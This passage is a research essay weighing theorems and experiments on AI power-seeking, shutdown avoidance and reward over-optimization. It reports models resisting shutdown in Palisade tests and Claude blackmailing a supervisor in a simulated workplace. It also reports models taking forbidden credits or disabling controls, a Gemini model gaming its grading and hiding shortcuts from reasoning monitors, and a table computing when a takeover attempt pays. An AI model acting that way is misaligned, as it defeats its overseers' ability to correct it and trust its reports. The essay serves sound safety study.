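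### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's parameters. Training searches through these settings, and many of them can produce the same function.

Suppose a toy network has ten on-off switches. One function that fits the data is a straight line, which depends on only three of the switches. The other seven can be set any way, so 2⁷, or 128, settings produce it. Another 64 functions fit the data but are wrong on new data, and each depends on all ten switches, so only one setting produces each. If we pick at random from the functions that fit, the odds are 64 to 1 against the straight line, but if we pick from the settings that fit, they are 2 to 1 in favor of it. Counting settings can therefore explain why networks generalize, and Hubinger thought a valid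 counting argument for scheming could take this form.

Turner agreed that counting parameter settings is much more appropriate and cited some evidence that it approximates what training finds. But Hubinger himself accepted that nobody understands a large network's parameters well enough to count the settings that produce scheming. Belrose added that "more settings produce schemers than honest models" is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

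A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave a reason the claim might be true. A specific goal such as helpfulness takes up space in a network, but a network could have a much shorter specification that amounts to "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory. Many settings would then produce some arbitrary goal, and if the network is clever enough, any of them could lead it to behave well during training. The commenter accepted that deception also has a disadvantage, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thought this might matter very little.

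The suggestion depends on the network storing its goal separately from the machinery that plans how to achieve it. Belrose and Pope doubted that training would produce this separation. They argued that a planner that can serve any possible goal must store information irrelevant to its current goal, and that a network trained for particular tasks can be more efficient by specializing. They preferred to think of a goal as a pattern that people recognize in behavior afterwards.

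They also argued that a network with an explicit objective might not pursue it creatively. For example, suppose a hospital system uses a language model to generate many operation plans, then chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on old cases. With enough plans to choose from, it would find one that exploits flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be unlikely to propose blackmailing the administrator, because that plan would not score best on features learned from past lawsuits. Leaving patients untreated would be a serious proxy failure, but it would not involve seeking power.

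### Agents trained on long tasks

Much of this dispute concerned the chatbots of 2023, which developers trained mainly to predict text and then adjusted with a modest amount of human feedback. Turner's memo explicitly excludes systems purposely trained to be agentic and autonomous.

A commenter asked Turner about models trained for a very long time to achieve specific outcomes in a wide variety of environments. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency, but he did not think it would lead to catastrophe by default. Many people worried about scheming expected powerful AI to come from such training, so whether his conclusion applies to future systems depends on how developers build them.

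Planning at run time also brings a system closer to the theorems' agents. A program that searches for the plan with the highest score will choose differently as soon as someone changes how plans are scored, so it is retargetable in the sense of Turner's second paper. A network that has only learned habits from past rewards may need retraining before it behaves differently. Many systems combine search with learned habits. AlphaZero, which plays board games, uses a network to suggest and evaluate moves and a search to compare them. Turner noted that it still plays extremely well without the search, which suggests that much of its skill comes from what the network has learned.

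An agent trained on outcomes for a long time might learn a set of reliable methods rather than come to care about outcomes in general. Fixed methods are less likely to be enough when success requires planning through unfamiliar situations, so the theorems are more relevant there, though they don't establish which goals the agent will have learned.

### Amodei's weaker version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the question again in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the usual pessimistic argument as a claim about learning. In this argument, developers train a model to pursue many different goals in many environments. Gaining power helps in most of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, and then seeks it in the real world at people's expense.

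This argument requires that seeking power was rewarded during training and that the model carried the lesson over to new situations. It doesn't require goals to be random. The addition example doesn't count against it and might support it a little, since it shows networks learning a general rule from a few cases. But a model trained to write apps and prove theorems might equally learn to finish tasks by working on them.

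Amodei thinks the argument mistakes a vague story about incentives for a proof. After more than a decade of working with AI, he is skeptical of predicting from first principles how models will generalize. He particularly objects to the hidden assumption that a model pursues a single, narrow goal and considers only results. He reads Anthropic's research as suggesting that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, from the text they are first trained on. He writes that later training is believed mostly to select among these personas, and that it can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

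He rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but he still considers it a risk. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to handle longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might also seek power only because it has a power-hungry personality, with no further goal.

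The weaker version does not depend on any of the theorems, because it is not a claim about most goals. It holds only that something *could* go wrong in one of many ways, which makes it easier to defend but leaves open how likely catastrophe is. Amodei supports it with misbehavior that Anthropic has seen in tests of its own models, and he thinks the danger is real enough to justify considerable sacrifices.

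One critic replied that Amodei had inferred too much from how current systems behave. In the critic's view, the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, visible in markets, biology and computer security, and current models may fail to act on it only because they are not yet very capable. The critic also argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what people want from it, and that even if someone built a capable AI without the tendency, someone else could build a stronger one that had it.

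A defender of Amodei answered that an agent can understand an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might recognize that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing some software. If its training has shaped it to write code, rather than to maximize the probability that the code gets written, it may accept the argument and keep writing code. People often behave this way. Experts in established fields rely heavily on trained judgment and seldom work everything out from their final goals. But the defender acknowledged that landing on the Moon required people to plan backwards from a distant result.

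The critic is right that present models cannot show how models with much greater capabilities will behave. But the claim that any sufficiently useful AI must seek power is much stronger than anything Turner proved. His theorems compare goals in a fixed world and do not measure how much capability an agent loses if it declines to take power. That loss might be very small for an AI that writes software, but it could be much larger for one that must compete with rivals willing to take whatever they can.

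## What experiments on trained models show

If the theorems describe trained systems, the systems' behavior should show it. Turner and colleagues' results, and Krakovna and Kramár's, suggest that agents will avoid shutdown and gather options or resources whatever their task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that whatever an objective leaves out will get worse as a system optimizes harder. Researchers have reported all three kinds of behavior, but each can have causes unrelated to the theorems.

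A language model learns from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that fight to survive. It may treat an artificial scenario as fiction and play the expected part. It may misunderstand which of two instructions takes priority, or its training may have rewarded the behavior directly. Each explanation predicts that something different would make the behavior less common:

| Possible cause | What should reduce the behavior |
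|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Making the behavior useless for the task |
| Imitation of human text | Making the situation less like familiar stories |
| Role-play | Removing dramatic stakes and signs of a test |
| Ambiguous instructions | Stating clearly what takes priority |
| Direct reinforcement | Training on tasks that don't reward the behavior |

Learned habits and instrumental reasoning can overlap as causes of a model's behavior. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn a habit of working around obstacles, and this habit will often lead to the same actions as instrumental reasoning would.

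### The evidence in 2023

Crawford's 2023 survey found only three experiments on power-seeking. In one, OpenAI trained two pairs of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. Over tens of millions of games, the hiders learned to use boxes to barricade themselves in a room, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps. The hiders then began taking the ramps into the room with them, and eventually locked every movable object in place before the seekers could reach it.

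OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment rewarded agents only for hiding or seeking successfully, so they discovered for themselves that controlling objects was useful. Carlsmith saw this as evidence that AIs can learn the value of resources. But the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them, and each win from locking objects away reinforced the habit. The hiders also had only one goal, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorem compares many. A closer test of the theorem would give agents a range of tasks in the same world and count how many led them to lock up the objects.

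Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at replicating on their own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The test measured ability, so the result is little evidence about whether a more capable model would choose to do these things.

The third experiment was a questionnaire. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write multiple-choice questions about topics such as power, wealth and survival, then put the questions to other models. Larger models, and those with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar objected that models might give such answers only because their training data contains similar text, and that expressing willingness to do something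 is different from doing it. Larger models are also better at imitating text, so the effect of size doesn't rule out the possibility that they are repeating patterns in their training data.

### Shutdown

Later researchers gave models tasks to carry out. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad examines in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

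The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

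Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supported this reading with a follow-up on three leading models. When they clarified the strengthened request by explaining how to comply, resistance disappeared.

Resistance to shutdown also disappeared when the models were told the reason was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. This is strong evidence against a desire to survive, because a model with that desire would have had more reason to resist after being told this. Ambiguous instructions explain the results much better.

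The original behavior still resembles what the theorems describe in one respect, since a model that keeps itself running to finish a list of math problems may be avoiding shutdown only as a means to an end. But most of the models gave up the math when clearly told to, so they evidently prioritized following instructions over finishing. The theorems don't predict which of the two a trained model will prioritize. An experiment could test for instrumental reasoning by telling the models that the remaining problems no longer count. If they still resisted shutdown, finishing the task could not be the reason.

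Thorstad adds that the study covers a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that the problem is largely with Grok 4. He suggests the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread resistance. This seems too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in about nine out of ten runs before the researchers told them to comply.

In the best-known case from Anthropic's simulated-workplace study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave the company's Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

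Blackmail was a means to an end here, and ambiguous instructions are a less plausible explanation than in the math test. Role-play is more plausible, because a deadline and a compromising secret in the same mailbox make a familiar plot. The study also found that models behaved differently when researchers manipulated their awareness of being tested. A useful comparison would keep the affair but have someone else decide on the shutdown. A model reasoning about how to stay on would then have less use for the secret, while one following the plot might use it anyway.

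### Options and resources

Some tests of whether models will seize an advantage come close to suggesting that they do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes one in which models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. It notes that the models occasionally altered the board in their favor, especially when the researchers told them they could not win by normal play.

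Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such hints and to separate the rival explanations. They gave ten models seven routine computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account with more computing power or to disable controls that are about to shut something down.

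Each job came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Each version accounts for 210 runs:

| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
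| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the most informative. Only the usefulness of the shortcut changed, and the number of models' runs that included it fell from 17 to 1. Imitation doesn't easily explain this, since a model copying a familiar pattern would have less reason to care whether the shortcut worked. Role-play would lead us to expect more shortcuts when the stakes are dramatic, but raising the stakes made no difference. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut. (Models may of course suspect a test without writing it down.)

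Unclear rules explain some of the cases but not most. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the model took a shortcut to complete the task in 83. Before taking the shortcut, the model had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits in 69 of these cases, and had tried the official route in 74.

That last figure also shows that this behavior is far from what the theorems describe, because these models usually sought extra resources after the approved method had failed. The test shows that usefulness affects what models do within a task. To test instrumental convergence, researchers would have to offer the same resource to agents with very different tasks. It would be particularly informative to see whether agents collect spare credits before they need them.

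The behavior also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, while the other eight models together took it in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. All ten had the same tasks and incentives, so the shortcut's usefulness alone was not enough to make a model take it. For example, when the official route was blocked in the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the job unfinished.

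In a follow-up on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the forbidden route in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Mia Hopman and colleagues found low rates of scheming in realistic settings in March 2026, and that the rates were very sensitive to prompt phrases encouraging the model to act independently. Models often made risky choices in tests that put them under more pressure in simulated dangerous situations. Developers' own tests have also had mixed results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's newer model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading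 during training.

### What reinforcement learning adds

None of these tests rules out direct reinforcement, because training that rewards completed tasks could teach a model to take useful shortcuts and ignore useless ones. To investigate this, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages of training.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. It used 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues created in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks cover deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behavior and pretending to be aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the relevant behavior.

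OLMo's developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people or models rate as better. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
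| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

A larger model from the same family also went down, from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% at the end. In these results, more reinforcement learning did not always mean more power-seeking. Even the early rise came mostly from preference training, which accounts for 13 of the 21 percentage points.

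These results are weaker evidence against Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents. That argument requires the agent to discover, during training, outcomes that only power makes possible. A model trained to solve math problems gains nothing by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, so its training has little chance to reinforce such behavior. Comparing it with a model trained on long projects in which extra resources do help would be more informative.

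The measurements are also open to doubt, because the models only described what they would do and some of the questions encourage a bad answer. In one, an AI is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt. The prompt asks it to include any steps that people might not immediately notice, and asks whether it would consider subtle approaches. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in question framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores and could not account for the decline. But a model that had become less likely to play along with any such scenario would also score lower.

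A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at the step-200 peak, which is little better than chance for a yes-or-no verdict. The low final figure is therefore more reliable than the high peak figure. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some may have reached this limit before proposing anything.

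### Optimizing an imperfect proxy

There is much better evidence that optimizing a proxy can make the real result worse. The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of how far a language model can optimize a learned reward before quality falls. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

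They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these formulas, in which α and β depend on the proxy:

Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

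In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

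Independent errors that follow a bell curve would not make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. One possible cause is the competition between attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But the experiment measured only a single overall score, so it can't show whether the language model's output got worse on some quality the proxy omitted. Researchers could test this by scoring several qualities separately, such as accuracy, clarity and politeness, putting only some of them in the proxy, and tracking the others.

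*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, although length was an obvious possible cause, since a system can exploit a proxy that favors long answers.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This does not support the idea that more capable systems exploit flawed objectives more. In 2022, however, Alexander Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents did exploit misspecified rewards more, and the gap between intended and actual behavior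 sometimes widened very suddenly. The effect of capability may depend on the task and on how much freedom the agent has.

More recent work asks how much better the result gets with a better proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the improvement in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

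√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results.

If *K* is not the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log *M* but raises the improvement by only about 41%. Once *K* is well above log *M*, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. More information about what people want therefore allows more optimization, but with very quickly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimization to get worse with long-running agents, possibly with catastrophic results, but their experiments concern single answers to single questions. In these experiments, as in Gao and colleagues', over-optimization leads to a worse answer, which is far less severe than the unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's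 theorem allows.

### A penalty that taught silence

In a Google training run, a proxy failed in a way that is harder to notice. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning as well. The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but a model can also reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning.

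Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), found that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

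Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have thought it was improving. This fits the general prediction that optimizing a measured quantity can damage unmeasured ones, but it doesn't match the mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof. Nothing suggests that honest solutions and clean-looking reasoning were competing for a limited budget; the model had an easier way to avoid the penalty.

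Direct reinforcement is enough to explain the model's silence about its shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that the penalty also made the model take more shortcuts, since ordinary rewards for passing tests might have done that. It also does not show that the model was deliberately hiding anything. There would be evidence of that if, under the same training, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often when it had reason to think someone would read its reasoning. The run was also small and was not part of training any model that Google released.

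How often trained models cheat varies. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the Google run, though, a fall in cheating is more convincing if the researchers measured it from the models' actions rather than the models' accounts of them.

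## The steps from power-seeking or proxy failure to catastrophe

If the theorems describe real systems, capable AIs will keep their options open and neglect whatever their objectives omit. Many companies and politicians do this too, and humanity has survived them. To predict a catastrophe, one must also argue that AIs would do so to a much greater extent, that this would harm people, and that people would be unable to stop them.

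### How far an agent would go

Thorstad distinguishes three claims about power. He found two in Bostrom's thesis: goal realization (power would help with many goals) and goal pursuit (many agents will pursue it). The third, *catastrophic goal pursuit*, is that many agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad's example of money and bank robbery also shows how different pursuing a goal is from pursuing it catastrophically. He pursues money, since he hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. This is partly because they expect to fail, but Thorstad thinks most people would also find world domination unappealing. Knowing that someone works for a salary therefore tells us very little about whether they would take over the world.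 The comparison is less reassuring if a few exceptions are enough to cause a disaster, since some people have tried to conquer as much of the world as they could.

Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees, in answer to the common reply that a misaligned AI would lack our scruples. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He suggests two ways an AI's values could be bad enough for a catastrophe. The AI might give far too little weight to the disempowerment of people, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Stuart Russell's example is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumors to test drugs on them.

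Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because the aim was to reduce suffering. He argues that a system that understands morality this well is unlikely to take an instruction so literally. This is a fair answer to the idea that a superintelligence would misunderstand us, but it is weaker evidence about how one would act, because models can know a rule and still break it, as some did in tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

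Tarsney describes an argument that needs weaker assumptions. If agents tend to seek power by default, the argument may need only the premise that we can't be extremely confident, before first deploying an agent, that training has removed this tendency. It must then explain why a superhuman AI that values power would be catastrophic. Tarsney mentions several possibilities. The AI might succeed and leave humanity powerless, it might use its power for a final goal that is ruinous for us, or it might find that the best way to secure power is to kill or enslave anyone who could threaten it. He does not endorse the whole argument, because he is unsure whether such tendencies will be hard to remove.

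Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Thorstad thinks an argument can justify the attention governments now give to the risk only if it shows that catastrophic pursuit of power is likely. On the argument Tarsney describes, a failure to rule it out is already a reason for concern.

### What follows from avoiding shutdown

Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad presents it, has six premises. Powerful AI agents will become possible, people will have strong incentives to build them, and aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, this power-seeking will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that disempowerment will be a catastrophe.

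Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues support a different premise from the one that needs support. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to answer the objection that we could switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, so it bears on whether the attempt would succeed. It does not explain why an AI would make the attempt, which catastrophic goal pursuit was supposed to establish.

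The best reply is that the theorem covers harmless goals as well as ruinous ones. Most reward functions favor staying on, so even an AI that wants only to count sheep may have a reason to take control of its off switch from people. It would then conflict with people because they could shut it down, even if its goal had nothing to do with them. Thorstad accepts that this would support the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit if AIs believed they had to fully disempower humanity to prevent shutdown.

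Whether an AI would try to take over depends on the odds and the alternatives. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each year it runs and nothing once it is off. Each year there is a 1% chance that people will shut it down. It can accept this risk or try to take over, but if it tries and fails, people shut it down at once.

| Discount rate γ, per year | Value of accepting the risk | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success that makes trying worthwhile |
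|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

An infinitely patient agent, like those in the theorem about end states, would try to seize power however small its chance of success, because even a small yearly risk of shutdown is certain to end its rewards eventually. An impatient agent would try only if it was almost sure to succeed.

The alternatives to a takeover matter just as much. If the AI with a γ of 0.999 could reduce the yearly risk to 0.1% by being useful, waiting would be worth 500, and it would attempt a takeover only if the odds of success were better than even. It might also copy itself to another computer and leave people alone. Its other values matter too. At even odds and the original 1% risk, trying is worth 500 and waiting is worth 91, so an AI that valued avoiding the harm to people at more than 409 would not try.

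So the theorem bears on the disputed premise only when combined with facts about patience, risk and values that it does not supply. Turner and colleagues can address this gap only with their conjecture about resource accumulation. Thorstad considers whether a preference for keeping options open could support it, but he shares Gallow's doubt that disempowering people would preserve options. He adds that an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

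### POWER and power over people

POWER concerns only one agent's prospects. Adam Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI might disempower humanity, and he thinks many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that POWER matches none of the three.

One agent's POWER can rise without anyone else losing it, as an example with a three-room house shows. A person has keys to all three rooms and a robot has a key to one. Each wants to settle in a room, and the value each places on each room is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If both are very patient, the person's POWER is 3/4, the average value of the best of three rooms, and the robot's is 1/2.

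Suppose someone gives the robot copies of the two keys it lacks. The robot's POWER rises to 3/4, and the person's stays the same. Now suppose instead that keys can't be copied, and the robot takes those two from the person. The robot's POWER again rises to 3/4, but the person's falls to 1/2 because they can now use only one room.

Even when keys are scarce, the person may not lose anything. If the robot's goal is for the person to have their favorite room, it will open whichever door they choose, and they will do as well as they did at the start. The robot's gain hurts the person only if the two need something they can't both have and want different things done with it.

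In a post on TurnTrout, Turner's website, Jacob Stavrianos proves a result about games with a fixed total of winnings, where the players are in complete conflict. Power becomes scarcer in these games as the players improve, because each leaves fewer mistakes for the others to exploit.

Stavrianos also suspected that if all players have identical rewards, each can have as much power as in their own best case. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, hypothesizes a more general relationship between shared aims and scarcity, with this case and the earlier one as its extremes. People and AIs would probably fall between them.

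Harris, of Gladstone AI, used simulations to explore the intermediate steps. In one set, a simulated human first learned to pursue its goals on a three-by-three grid. A simulated AI then learned the best way to pursue its own goals while the human's behavior stayed fixed. When the two had identical goals, the human had more POWER if the AI was in the center, where it could move most freely, but when their goals were unrelated, the human had more POWER if the AI was stuck in a corner. Harris concluded that, at least in the settings tested, agents whose final goals don't compete still tend, on average, to compete over useful positions.

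This is evidence that unrelated goals can be enough to cause conflict. But in these simulations each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, so each cares about the other's position. In the house, each cares only about its own room, and unrelated goals cause no conflict as long as there are enough keys. The simulations also assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human never adapts.

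### What a model of extinction would have to include

*Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, examines which models could tell us anything about human extinction, rather than proposing another model. It focuses on the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, which it calls *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns the limit of extreme optimization, which real systems may never approach.

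They take an argument for the hypothesis and work out what a model must contain to represent it. In their example, Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A useful model for testing Bob's argument can leave out most of physics, but it must include the Moon's motion.

| Step in the argument for extinction | What a model needs | Example that fails |
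|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly | Human concerns that are made of simpler parts | An agent whose two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings | A world in which almost anything can be altered or dismantled | A virtual conference venue made of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
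| A powerful agent can get round restrictions | At least one way of doing so | A model of Earth built in the game *Minecraft* |

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues consider four ways to get around a restriction. Suppose people draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a helper that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or discover a technique its makers never thought of. To represent these methods, a model needs, respectively, other agents or forces that react flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the physical world, and workings that the designer does not know about.

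Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. The modeller must have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy, and an outstanding team of experts must be able to find strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. The second condition is hard to meet together with the others. The real world meets all the others, but nobody can solve for nearly optimal strategies in it. Simple Markov decision processes can be solved, but they usually lack people who react, objects to dismantle and anything that represents extinction. The paper concludes that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, because a theory would be too complicated and an experiment might mean building the dangerous system.

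If they are right, the lack of a complete model is weak evidence against the danger and no evidence for it. Anyone trying to prove that AI is safe would face the same difficulty. They also allow that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model, which is roughly what the existing theorems do. But the parts interact, which weakens this approach. For example, people might notice an AI gathering resources and try to stop it, which would give the AI a reason to act against them sooner.

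### A theorem about catastrophe itself

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to derive catastrophe from a flawed objective in one step. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

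Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it does little good or harm. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there. The second understands its environment but not the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would know how to rearrange the world, and the result might be nothing like the world we know. If the designer is much better off with the first agent than with the second, the modeller chooses a threshold between the two results and counts anything below it as a catastrophe.

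The main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ *D*/*p*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* grows with the distance between the threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If *V* is the threshold and *v* is a number slightly above that result, then

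*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))

A simple case shows why small values of *p* are a problem. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent can reach only one outcome in a thousand, and a policy picked at random is safe 90% of the time. The proxy ranks all outcomes, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one it can reach. If the ranking is arbitrary, the agent's choice is safe only 1% of the time.

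The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Putting one safe outcome at the top of the ranking is almost useless, because there is only a 0.1% chance that the agent can reach it. Even with 1,000 safe outcomes at the top, the agent makes a safe choice only about 64% of the time. The designer needs about 2,300 safe outcomes there to do as well as a random policy. If the agent could reach only one outcome in a billion, the designer would need billions.

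Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power outages and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. The designer could patch this flaw after discovering it, but there are too many other possible flaws to list in advance. An outcome in this example is the whole future of the company's software and data. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

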